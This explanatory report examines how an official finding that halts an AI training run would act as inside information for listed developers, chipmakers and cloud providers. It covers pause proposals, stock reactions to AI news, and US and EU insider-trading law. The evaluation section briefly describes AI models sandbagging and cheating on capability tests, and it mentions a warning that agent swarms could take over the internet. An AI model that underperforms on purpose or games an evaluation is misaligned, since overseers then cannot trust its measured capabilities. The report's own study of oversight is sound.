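# International findings on AI capability as market-moving inside information

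## What is a halt finding, and why would investors care?

AI developers build a new model in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Some researchers want the option of stopping these runs before a model becomes too capable to control, and since the summer of 2026 several developers have wanted it too. An agreement to stop runs would need a halt trigger, which is a measured capability or an event that requires the developer to stop training. It would also need someone to decide whether a given run had met the trigger. That official decision, whichever way it goes, is a halt finding, and the international organisation that makes it is the finding body.

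As of December 2026, no body exists to make halt findings, and no treaty sets a trigger for a halt. But shares in several leading AI developers now trade publicly, as do shares in the companies that sell them chips and computing time. A halt finding would change all of these companies' expected earnings, and only a small group of people would know of it before publication.

### An invented case

Suppose a publicly traded developer, D, is training its next model on chips made by a supplier, C, in data centres rented from a cloud provider, P. C and P are also publicly traded. Investors bought D's shares partly because they hoped the next model would make money. D's government has joined an agreement under which training must stop once a model can complete 80% of an agreed set of AI research tasks without human help, and D's model has just passed that threshold.

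D is an issuer, a company whose shares or bonds the public can trade. The day before the finding body publishes its decision against D, that decision is inside information, which is unpublished information that would significantly affect a security's price. American lawyers call it material nonpublic information, or MNPI. If a director of D reads the decision on Tuesday evening and sells her shares on Wednesday morning, before the decision is published, she is insider trading (insider dealing, in Britain and the EU), which means dealing on inside information where the law forbids it. If she keeps her shares but tells her brother, who might sell his, she is tipping, which means passing inside information to someone who might trade on it.

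A finding that D has *not* met the trigger can also be inside information. If rumours of a halt have already pushed D's shares down, the clearance could push them back up, so someone who knows of it early will want to buy.

### The nearest things to a halt agreement

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes the most developed proposal for a pause, which comes from Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Evaluators test frontier models, the most capable at the time, for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models once they are notified. Work resumes after researchers have investigated the capability and the model meets defined safety thresholds.

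Versions of the scheme differ in who decides when to pause. Each developer might decide for itself under public pressure, or all of them might sign a formal agreement with one another. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This auditor would be a finding body without public authority. Felstead worries about antitrust law, because competitors who agree to stop making a product risk automatic condemnation under the US Sherman Act. A statute ordering the halt would largely remove the problem.

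*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the tools governments would need for a coordinated halt and grades how ready each one is. Limits on the computing power used in training and evaluations by outside parties both get a "high" grade, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. Capability thresholds, like the trigger in D's case, get only "medium" because defining them for real use would still take significant effort.

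In June 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. It was concerned about recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds its own successors. Anthropic wanted well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and it said a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". It acknowledged that no institution yet had both the authority and the technical capacity to decide when a model is too dangerous. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* pointed out that there were also no agreed thresholds and no way to confirm that rivals had stopped.

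On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to stop now. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* counted 1,293 names two days later, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Both companies then endorsed the statement. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the developers to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

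Pachocki went a step further in November and proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. The main yardstick would be perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Its logarithm, also called the loss, is an average over the $N$ tokens (words or fragments of words) in a text:

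$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(\text{token}_i \mid \text{earlier tokens})$$

A lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not claim to know which ones. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, values the measure for research but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. The measure covers only the first phase of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later phase in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, judge that such a limit would do some good, though less than other pacing proposals, and that developers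 could game it.

None of this is an official procedure. The US government does have an official procedure for testing finished models, but has chosen not to publish it. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, the leading companies agreed in August to a voluntary framework under which they can give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. A presidential order in June had assigned the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models are covered, and had allowed the benchmarks for that decision to be classified. The framework applies to models that are nearly ready to launch, so it cannot be used to stop a training run. But when a listed developer takes part, officials can hold unpublished test results about its next product for as long as a month, which already creates a smaller version of the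 secrecy problem that a halt finding would pose.

### From first measurement to publication

No agreement sets out the steps for making a finding, but the proposals and the outside assessments that developers already allow suggest how D's case would go.

An evaluator takes the first measurement by running the agreed tasks on a checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, which completes 83% of them. The evaluators and the D engineers who run the training, perhaps a dozen people in all, know the result. Some of them may not work for D. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Such evaluators would learn the result as early as any executive. A trigger based on loss would give D's engineers a longer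 head start, since they can watch the loss fall towards the limit during the run.

A single score is weak evidence, so a second team repeats the test. Models can underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and they can also score too high by cheating. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that every model in its cybersecurity evaluations cheated at least some of the time, according to Notebookcheck. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests checking for sandbagging by training the model further on the research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears. Repeating the test also increases the number of people who may know about the finding, because an evaluator who gets an urgent request to rerun a test can guess the reason without seeing the first score.

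The model passes again, and the finding body's staff write a provisional finding, which rests on judgement as much as on a number. Technical staff, lawyers and senior officials at the body now know of it. The closest real example is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, an AI evaluation institute, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain about it. A provisional finding against D could therefore still change, and someone who traded on it would be betting on the final outcome.

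D then receives the draft and a fixed time to reply. Its chief executive, directors, in-house lawyers and outside law firm read it. They may object to the measure itself. Under a perplexity limit, for example, they could argue that the figure depends on how finely a developer splits text into tokens, a problem Davidmanheim raises about comparing OpenAI with Anthropic. Suppose two equally good models have the same total loss of 720 on one passage. A developer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports 0.72 per token, and one that splits it into 1,100 reports about 0.65. If the limit is 0.70 and isn't adjusted for token count, only the second developer has to stop.

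D will also ask the finding body to remove trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say which ones relied on redacted material. A halt finding redacted this way would leave D's managers and the finding body's staff better informed than the market even after publication.

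The finding body's governing council then decides by vote, which removes most of the remaining uncertainty. Council members, who might well be government delegates, and their aides now know the outcome and the planned release date.

Notifying governments spreads the finding to more people than any earlier step. D's home government has to enforce the halt, and the countries that host P's data centres may have to check that the run has stopped. Under Alaga and Schuett's scheme, rival developers also learn of the finding, because they have to pause similar models. Several hundred people in a dozen capitals could easily know by this point. P's engineers may have worked it out before any of them. If D suspends the run as soon as the model fails its test, as Alaga and Schuett propose, the engineers can see the change in how D uses P's machines well before the council votes.

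Publication comes last, and with it the first chance for an ordinary shareholder in D to act.

### Who gains, who loses, and whose shares trade

The effect on D, C and P would depend on what the agreement requires. AI Futures Project describes a temporary pause in which developers must devote all their computing power to running existing models for customers. D would lose the future model but go on selling the current one, and P's data centres would stay busy. C would be at greater risk, because D would have less reason to order chips for its next run. C would fare worst under a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips, another plan that Barnett and colleagues discuss. D's rivals would take the lead if D alone had to stop, which is Anthropic's objection to a one-company pause, but they would share the loss if the agreement made them pause similar models. Someone who knew that a halt was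 coming but didn't know its terms might therefore guess wrong about every company except D.

Anthropic is the nearest real counterpart to D, since it does little besides AI. It became an issuer on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq after the largest initial public offering (first sale of shares to the public) in history. The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, had gone public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. It already had a successful rocket business (Tangermann, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, 2026), so a halt at xAI would affect only part of what its shareholders own. The same is true of Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, and Meta, both of which have traded for years.

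C and P have many counterparts. Nolan reports that Anthropic has computing deals with Amazon's cloud business, Google, Nvidia and AMD, all of which are listed or belong to listed companies. Google both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, so a finding against Anthropic would give investors reasons both to buy and to sell Alphabet's shares. Investors seem to treat these companies' fortunes as linked. *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Nvidia and Anthropic both fell sharply on 20 November in a general rout of technology shares, although a scandal at Nvidia and doubts about AI spending had much to do with it.

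OpenAI remains private, though it filed confidentially for a listing in June. *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview, calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public" given everything happening with safety. By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was meanwhile seeking up to $20 billion from investors, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Until it lists, investors can't sell OpenAI shares on an exchange ahead of a halt finding, but they could sell shares in Broadcom, the publicly traded company that builds OpenAI's custom chip.

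## Which share prices would it move, and by how much?

Suppose the finding body publishes its decision against D on a Tuesday evening, and C's shares fall 6% on Wednesday. Part of that fall might have happened anyway. Economists separate the two parts with an event study, which compares a share's return (the percentage change in its price) after some piece of news with the return it would probably have earned without the news. The difference is the abnormal return:

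$$AR_{i,t} = R_{i,t} - E[R_{i,t}]$$

Here $R_{i,t}$ is the actual return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $E[R_{i,t}]$ is the expected one. Nobody can observe the expected return, so researchers estimate it from the share's past. They take a stretch of trading days before the news, often between 120 and 250 of them, and fit a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the market's:

$$E[R_{i,t}] = \alpha_i + \beta_i R_{m,t}$$

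The market's return, $R_{m,t}$, is usually that of a broad index such as the S&P 500. The slope $\beta_i$ measures how strongly the share follows the market, and $\alpha_i$ is its average daily drift. If C has a $\beta$ of 2 and an $\alpha$ near zero, and the market fell 1% on Wednesday, C should have fallen about 2%. The remaining −4% is its abnormal return.

### Why one day's fall proves little

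Even that −4% could be chance, because share prices move every day without any identifiable cause. If C's abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2.5%, an abnormal move of at least 4%, up or down, happens about one day in nine.

Researchers normally get round this by averaging over many events or many companies. Neither would help much with a halt, because halt findings would be rare and each would hit all the chipmakers at once. If ten chipmakers fall on the same morning for the same reason, that is closer to one observation than to ten.

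Other news on the same day is a worse problem, because statistics can't remove it. On 20 November 2026 Nvidia lost 14% while the S&P 500 lost 3.7%. Nvidia had just reported strong earnings and raised its revenue outlook, but investors were already worried about the scandal at the company and about AI spending. As Bomey notes, Reuters also reported that day that US regulators were examining Nvidia's accounts. If a halt finding had come out that morning, nobody could have said how much of the 14% drop it caused.

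The market index can mislead too, because Nvidia is large enough to move the S&P 500. If Nvidia makes up 8% of the index, a 3.4% drop in its shares alone lowers the index by about 0.27%, and subtracting the index's return then hides some of the effect. An index without AI companies would be a better benchmark. Estimates for a newly listed developer are also difficult because it has hardly any price history. By 4 December, Anthropic's shares had traded for only eleven sessions.

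### 14 September 2026

The best test so far came on a Monday in September. The Saturday before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had then supported the idea. Investors now had to consider the possibility of a halt, although nobody had announced one.

*Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) gives prices from late that morning. Nvidia was down more than 3%, and Intel, AMD and Marvell were down between 5% and 6%. The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, which tracks chip companies, was down almost 6%. Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, although all three spend heavily on AI. Amazon was down about 1.6%.

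By the close the wider market had recovered a little, but the chipmakers mostly had not. Nvidia ended down 3.4% and the S&P 500 down 0.5%, according to *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026). AMD finished 4% lower and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML lost 6%, according to *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (The News International, 2026). The largest losses in these reports were at Arm, Marvell and Applied Materials, which fell between 7.1% and 9.7%, according to *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (APA, 2026).

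The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted as well. They are the two largest companies in the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79% while technology closed down 1.67%, according to *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

 Microsoft belongs to the technology sector, so those figures give no clue to where its shares ended.

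Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg why the two groups' shares might diverge. If AI continues to improve quickly, Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centres. If progress slows, they can stop building and collect the returns on what they already own, much as Amazon did when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic. David Wagner, a portfolio manager, similarly said in *综述丨人工智能股大跌拖累美国股指走低* (刘, 2026) that slower investment might hurt profits but would improve free cash flow, the cash a company has left after paying for its operations and investments.

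Chipmakers lack this protection because their sales depend on how fast their customers expand. Say P owns 100,000 of C's chips and buys 50,000 more each year. If P buys only 25,000 a year instead, its computing power still grows, but C's sales to P fall by half.

Other analysts doubted that spending would fall at all. Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and that China was not slowing down. Timothy Arcuri of UBS told clients that he also doubted spending would fall, because the leading labs had only recently launched large infrastructure projects. But he still saw a considerable new risk for chip shares, whose prices already reflected expectations of a very favourable build-out.

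It is hard to say how much of the day's movement came from the slowdown calls. Brent crude passed $108 a barrel that morning, the yield on ten-year US government bonds touched 5% for the first time in almost three years, and traders put the odds of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. Higher rates tend to hurt companies whose profits lie far in the future, including much of the AI industry. But oil and bond yields can't easily explain why Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, so the split between the two groups is better evidence of the calls' effect than the fall in either one.

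Choe reports that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7% in Tokyo after Altman backed a slowdown. But Altman had also said that OpenAI would probably not sell shares to the public until 2027, and that delay alone would have disappointed SoftBank's shareholders.

Amodei's essay also contained two pieces of news that pulled some shares in different directions. It raised the chance of a slowdown, and it warned that swarms of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta gained between 12% and 14%, which fits the warning better than the prospect of a slowdown. Investors would also learn two things from a finding against D, that training must stop and that a model now exists that can do something its government considers dangerous.

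The chipmakers' losses didn't last. Holloway (2026) reports in *The Weekly Close* that chip shares were surging and software shares sinking by 26 September, the reverse of 14 September, when Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe all rose more than 5%. Microsoft and other AI shares were rising too, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher as investors buy AI stocks; Microsoft rallies* (2026), and Nvidia reached a record high on 6 October. Investors may have concluded that no slowdown was coming, which they would have less reason to do after a binding halt.

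### Four other shocks

The largest reaction to a single piece of AI news came on 27 January 2025, when Nvidia fell 17% and lost almost $600 billion in market value. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that performed almost as well as the best American models and seemed to have cost far less to train, and investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Nvidia regained about half of the loss the next day. Reuters (2025) reported that investors were still questioning the heavy spending on AI chips a month later.

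DeepSeek had published R1 on 20 January, a week before the crash. An event study covering only the release date and the next day or two would have missed the crash. Investors took a week to work out what a public technical document meant for chip sales, and they might be just as slow with a halt finding full of benchmark scores and redactions.

The order of 12 June 2026 is the closest governments have come to a halt. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline. Anthropic's shares weren't trading yet, so the closest available measure of the market's reaction would have been the share price of Amazon, which had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. In *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, Roytburg (2026) attributes more than half of Amazon's record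 profit in the previous quarter to Anthropic. But Roytburg reports no fall in the shares of Amazon or any other listed partner, and quotes analysts who give reasons not to expect a large one. Amazon sells rival models through its Bedrock service, and Dion Hinchcliffe of the Futurum Group thought a company that was behind in AI would hardly be hurt by a setback to the leader.

Alphabet's shares fell nearly 4.5% on 16 July 2026 after reports that it had postponed the release of its next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also fell, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026), although Meta and Amazon, as rivals, might have been expected to gain. Weak retail sales figures came out the same day and could account for part of the declines.

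On 4 December Nvidia was down nearly 8% in afternoon trading. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI was falling behind its revenue targets for the quarter, which would leave it less money for computing power. But Semafor had reported that Nvidia might miss that day's deadline for a quarterly filing, and a late filing can be a sign of accounting trouble. Inquisitr's *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide* (2026) also mentions unexpectedly weak US jobs figures and a week of warnings about encryption.

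One way to choose between the explanations is to look at companies that only one of them affects. Nvidia's filing matters little to AMD or Broadcom, yet they were down about 8% and 7.8%. CoreWeave, which leases data centres to AI developers, had lost 11.8%. SoftBank is the most useful case because Tokyo closes several hours before the US government releases its jobs figures. Its shares went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss there after the OpenAI report, a drop of 19% from the early price. So the OpenAI report probably caused much of the fall in these shares, though worry about Nvidia's filing may have added to Nvidia's own fall.

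The table below shows each fall with the market's movement subtracted. It uses an $\alpha$ of zero and two values of $\beta$, so the abnormal returns are rough and don't replace estimates from a fitted model.

| Date | News | Share | Actual return | S&P 500 | Abnormal return if β = 1 | Abnormal return if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | DeepSeek's R1 | Nvidia | −17.0% | −1.5% | −15.5% | −14.0% |
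| 16 July 2026 | Gemini delay | Alphabet | −4.5% | −0.5% | −4.0% | −3.5% |
| 14 September 2026 | Slowdown calls | Nvidia | −3.4% | −0.5% | −2.9% | −2.4% |
| 4 December 2026 (afternoon) | OpenAI's revenue; Nvidia's filing | Nvidia | −8.0% | −1.4% | −6.6% | −5.2% |

With a daily standard deviation of 2.5%, Nvidia would move as much as the September figure on about one day in three or four. Only the DeepSeek fall is far too large to be chance. The December figure would be unusual in a calm year, but Nvidia had lost almost half its value between 6 October and 20 November, so large daily moves had become common.

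### What investors already expect

Good results can lower a share price if investors hoped for better. The Star's *Nasdaq sinks as AI worries hit chipmakers* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia chip index fell 4.65% on 7 July after excellent results from Samsung. Later that month, the memory-chip maker SK Hynix lost 9.61% after a record quarterly profit, according to Semafor's *Chip firms lead tech stocks rout despite blockbuster earnings* (2026). Prices react to the part of the news that investors didn't expect, and they would react to a halt finding in the same way.

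Say a share in C is worth 100 if D's training continues and 70 if it stops, and investors think a halt has a 10% chance. Before the finding, the share should trade at the average of the two values, weighted by their chances:

$$0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 70 = 97$$

D's share price falls from 97 to 70 (27.8%) if the finding goes against D, and rises from 97 to 100 (3.1%) if the finding body clears it. Weighted by their probabilities, the two moves cancel out, so an outsider can't expect to profit by trading beforehand. Someone who knows the result can benefit either way. On 10,000 shares, selling before a halt avoids a loss of 270,000, while buying before a clearance earns 30,000.

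More generally, if a halt would destroy a fraction $L$ of the share's value and investors give it a probability $p$, the returns are:

$$\text{halt: } -\frac{L(1-p)}{1-pL} \qquad\qquad \text{clearance: } \frac{pL}{1-pL}$$

With $L$ fixed at 30%, the outcome depends heavily on $p$:

| Chance of a halt | Price of C beforehand | Return on a halt | Return on a clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7 | −29.8% | +0.3% |
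| 10% | 97 | −27.8% | +3.1% |
| 50% | 85 | −17.6% | +17.6% |
| 90% | 73 | −4.1% | +37.0% |

If rumours raise the perceived chance of a halt from 10% to 50%, C's shares lose 12.4% before anyone publishes anything. At 50%, advance knowledge of a clearance is worth as much as advance knowledge of a halt, and at 90% it is worth far more. Real prices would be a little lower than these, because investors want to be paid for bearing risk.

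The same arithmetic limits what anyone can learn from 14 September. Nvidia's abnormal fall of about 3% could equally mean that the chance of a halt rose by 10 percentage points and a halt would cut Nvidia's value by 30%, or that the chance rose by 5 points and a halt would cut it by 60%. Luria thought the chance had hardly moved, because the labs had not announced a moratorium on training: "Until they say that, they’re not actually slowing down." If most investors agreed with him, share prices would fall far more in a real halt than they did in September. For a surprise halt that covered every leading developer, DeepSeek's effect on Nvidia, about 15%, is a more sensible starting point than 3%, though it is still a guess.

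### What would change the sign or the size

A halt at D alone ought to help its rivals, as Ives argued. But the rivals' models are probably not far behind, and the finding shows investors that the finding body is willing to stop a run. Take a rival, E, whose shares are also worth 100 without a halt of its own and 70 with one. Investors give that halt a 10% chance, so E trades at 97. With D out of the race, E would be worth 105 if it could carry on training, and still 70 if it had to stop. Should investors now put E's chance of a halt at 40%, its price becomes:

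$$0.6 \times 105 + 0.4 \times 70 = 91$$

E loses 6.2% on the news that its competitor must stop. It would gain only if investors put its own risk below about 23%. Meta and Amazon shares fell after Gemini's delay, which is weak evidence that bad news for one developer can outweigh the advantage it gives the others.

The length of the halt matters most to D. Suppose 40 of D's 100 in value comes from profits that its next model will earn, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year. A six-month halt that only delays those profits would cost D about 1.9, or 2% of its share price, while an indefinite halt would cost all 40. The loss would fall between those figures if D also lost customers during a temporary halt. That risk would be small if every developer stopped together and serious if D stopped alone.

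Some companies outside the agreement would gain. Software firms rose on 14 September because investors had feared competition from AI, and a long halt would delay that competition. Developers in countries that hadn't signed would gain too, unless the agreement also cut off their chip supply. Roytburg notes that Z.AI, a leading Chinese lab, raised another $5 billion on the weekend of the slowdown calls.

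The effect on cloud providers like P depends on whether the money they save is worth more than the business they lose. By autumn, investors were tired of the spending on AI. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October after it reported free cash flow of minus $9.07 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks fall as Alphabet tumble reignites AI spending worries* (2026), although its revenue had also missed expectations. Meta's shares had fallen about 7% a week earlier, even though its revenue was higher than analysts expected. Fortune (2026) had already reported in July that the big spenders were losing ground in the stock market to the chipmakers they were paying.

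A halt that let these companies spend less while their existing services kept growing could therefore lift their shares, as it seemed to do in September. But investors might instead take the halt as a sign that AI will earn less than they had hoped, and AI-related shares would then fall together. They fell together on 22 October, the day of Meta's fall. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as AI spending jitters spark tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the Philadelphia chip index lost nearly 6% that day and CoreWeave more than 10%.

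CoreWeave would be in danger either way because its whole business is leasing computers to AI developers, whereas Alphabet can stop building and rely on advertising revenue. After a finding against D, P's shares could move in either direction if P resembles Alphabet, but would almost certainly fall if it resembles CoreWeave.

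## When does an unfinished finding become inside information?

C's share price depends on how likely investors think a halt is, so someone who learns that the chance has changed can profit without knowing what the finding body will decide. Suppose the evaluators who first tested D's model suspect that it cheated. They give its 83% score almost no weight and still put the chance of a halt at 10%, as the market does. A second team then repeats the test with better safeguards against cheating, and the model passes again. Everyone who sees this result now puts the chance at 40%. Since C is worth 100 if D's training continues and 70 if it stops, a share in C is now worth:

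$$0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 70 = 88$$

Investors don't know about the repeat test and still pay 97 for a share of C. Someone who does know can sell the shares short, which means borrowing them, selling them and buying them back later to return them. She gains 27 a share if the halt comes and loses 3 if it doesn't, so her expected gain is $0.4 \times 27 - 0.6 \times 3 = 9$, about 9% of the price. She will probably lose a little, but it is still a very good bet, and she can make it long before the council votes.

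Whether the law forbids the trade depends partly on who she is and how she heard of the test. It also depends on whether the test result is inside information, a question American and European courts answer in slightly different ways.

### Probability and magnitude in American law

The American standard for materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). After TSC's shareholders voted on selling their company to National Industries, one of them complained that the official statement about the sale left out important facts. An appeals court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The justices thought this bar was too low, because managers afraid of lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia. They held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would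 see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The fact need not change the investor's decision, so someone who read about the repeat test and kept her shares in C could still have found it important.

A halt that may never happen is harder to judge than a settled fact. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Basic v Levinson* (1988), a merger case. Basic had been in contact with a buyer, Combustion Engineering, since 1976 and had publicly denied three times that merger talks were under way. In December 1978 its board endorsed an offer of $46 a share, and shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued. Basic argued that merger talks don't become material until the two companies agree in principle on price and structure. The Court rejected this rule and held that materiality depends on both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the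 company as a whole.

The council's vote on D resembles an agreement in principle, so a director of D who sold her shares after the repeat test couldn't defend herself merely by saying the council hadn't voted yet.

The same test result can be material for one company and not for another, because materiality depends partly on how large the effect would be. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with an earlier judge that a takeover is the most important event in a small company's life, so news of one can become material earlier than news of a lesser deal, even though most early talks fail. If an indefinite halt would again reduce D's value from 100 to 60, a test result that raises the chance of a halt from 10% to 40% lowers D's value from 96 to 84, a fall of 12.5%. For a conglomerate that would lose only 2 of its 100, the same result lowers its value from 99.8 to 99.2, or about 0.6%, which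 a court might well find immaterial.

To judge probability, the justices suggested looking for signs of serious interest at the top of the company, such as board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. Here, those signs might include a date for the council's vote or talks with D's government about enforcement. The justices also held that a company's need for secrecy has no bearing on materiality. By the same reasoning, the finding body's grounds for keeping the repeat test confidential, however good, would not make the result any less material.

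### What counts as "precise" in Europe and Britain

The EU applies the Market Abuse Regulation, or MAR (*Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2014), and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. Under Article 7, inside information must be precise, unpublished, related directly or indirectly to an issuer or its securities, and likely to have a significant effect on the price of those securities if published. The word "indirectly" matters for C and P because a report on D's model might not mention either of them.

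Information is precise if it indicates something that exists or has happened, or that may reasonably be expected to, and if it is specific enough for someone to draw a conclusion about its possible effect on prices. It meets the separate price requirement if a reasonable investor would be likely to use it as part of the basis for a decision, a test that resembles the American standard.

The closest precedent for a slow official process is the EU Court of Justice's *Markus Geltl v Daimler AG* (2012). After a shareholders' meeting in April 2005, Daimler's chief, Jürgen Schrempp, began to think of leaving early. He told the chairman of the supervisory board on 17 May, and other board members heard during June and July. Daimler began preparing a press release on 10 July. A committee backed the plan on the evening of 27 July, and the full supervisory board approved it the next morning. The shares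 rose sharply when Daimler announced the news. Markus Geltl and other investors who had sold before the rise sued Daimler for announcing it late.

A German court had found that there was no inside information before the committee met. The EU Court of Justice held that an intermediate step can itself be precise information, because otherwise people who knew of it could profit at other investors' expense. Under MAR, an intermediate step is now inside information if it meets all the requirements by itself. EU issuers have not had to publish intermediate steps since June 2026, but these steps can still be inside information.

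Under the same judgment, a future event must have a "realistic prospect" of happening, which excludes implausible events but doesn't require a high probability. In 2014 Britain's Upper Tribunal went into more detail in *Hannam v FCA*. A banker, Ian Hannam, was contesting a decision by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, that he had disclosed inside information about an oil company. The tribunal held that a prospect can be realistic without being more likely than not, and it declined to set a percentage. It also required only a real prospect of an effect on price, and counted any effect that isn't trivial as significant. A rise of 1p may be trivial for a £10 share, for example, but not for a 2p share.

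A 40% chance of a halt and a 9% gap in C's price should satisfy both the European and the American tests. The tests differ more when the danger is unlikely. In the United States, a very large effect can make up for a low probability. The EU Court of Justice held that a larger effect doesn't reduce the probability required for information to be precise, though size and probability both count towards the price effect. If a halt would ruin D but is implausible, the future halt isn't precise information in Europe. The test score might be, because it already exists. It would count as inside information if investors were likely to act on it, so the difference between the tests matters less than it first seems.

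P raises another problem, because a halt could push its shares either way. In Hannam's case, the tribunal had required information to indicate the direction of the price move. Clifford Chance's *Inside information* (2015) reported that the EU Court of Justice rejected that approach the following year, in *Jean-Bernard Lafonta v Autorité des marchés financiers* (2015). Britain was still in the EU at the time. Lafonta chaired Wendel, which had used derivatives to prepare a large purchase of shares in another company, Saint-Gobain, without disclosing the plan. The French regulator fined him, and he argued that nobody could have predicted whether the news would raise or lower Wendel's share price. The judges answered that the precision requirement excludes only vague or general information. They reasoned that if direction mattered, insiders could use their uncertainty as a pretext for staying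 silent and profit in the meantime.

Solicitors Journal's *Inside look* acknowledges that a trader may find it hard to profit without knowing which way the price will move. Options can solve this problem. Suppose P trades at 100 and will move to either 85 or 115 when the finding comes out. A trader buys one option to sell at 100 and another to buy at 100, for a total of 6. One will pay 15, so she makes 9 whichever way P moves.

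### From the first score to the vote

The table follows C through D's case. The chances after the repeat test are invented too, and the market price stays at 97 because nothing has leaked.

| What insiders know | Chance of a halt | Value of C | Expected gain from selling short at 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score, which evaluators distrust | 10% | 97 | 0% |
| Repeat test confirms it | 40% | 88 | 9.3% |
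| Staff write a provisional finding against D | 60% | 82 | 15.5% |
| D raises a strong objection | 30% | 91 | 6.2% |
| Council votes for a halt | 100% | 70 | 27.8% |

The first score is the borderline case. The evaluators think it is worthless, but both legal tests concern investors, who might sell C at once if they read that D's model had scored 83% against a limit of 80%. A reasonable investor, however, would also consider the suspicion of cheating.

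An American court found a single early result sufficient in *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur*, the 1968 decision that introduced the weighing of probability against magnitude. In November 1963, a mining company's test hole in Canada had turned up unusually rich copper. LexPlug's *Securities Exchange Commission v Texas Gulf Sulphur Co* reports that the court considered this one drill core already material and took the insiders' own trading as evidence of that. If an evaluator shorted C because of the first score, her trade would similarly be evidence that the score was material.

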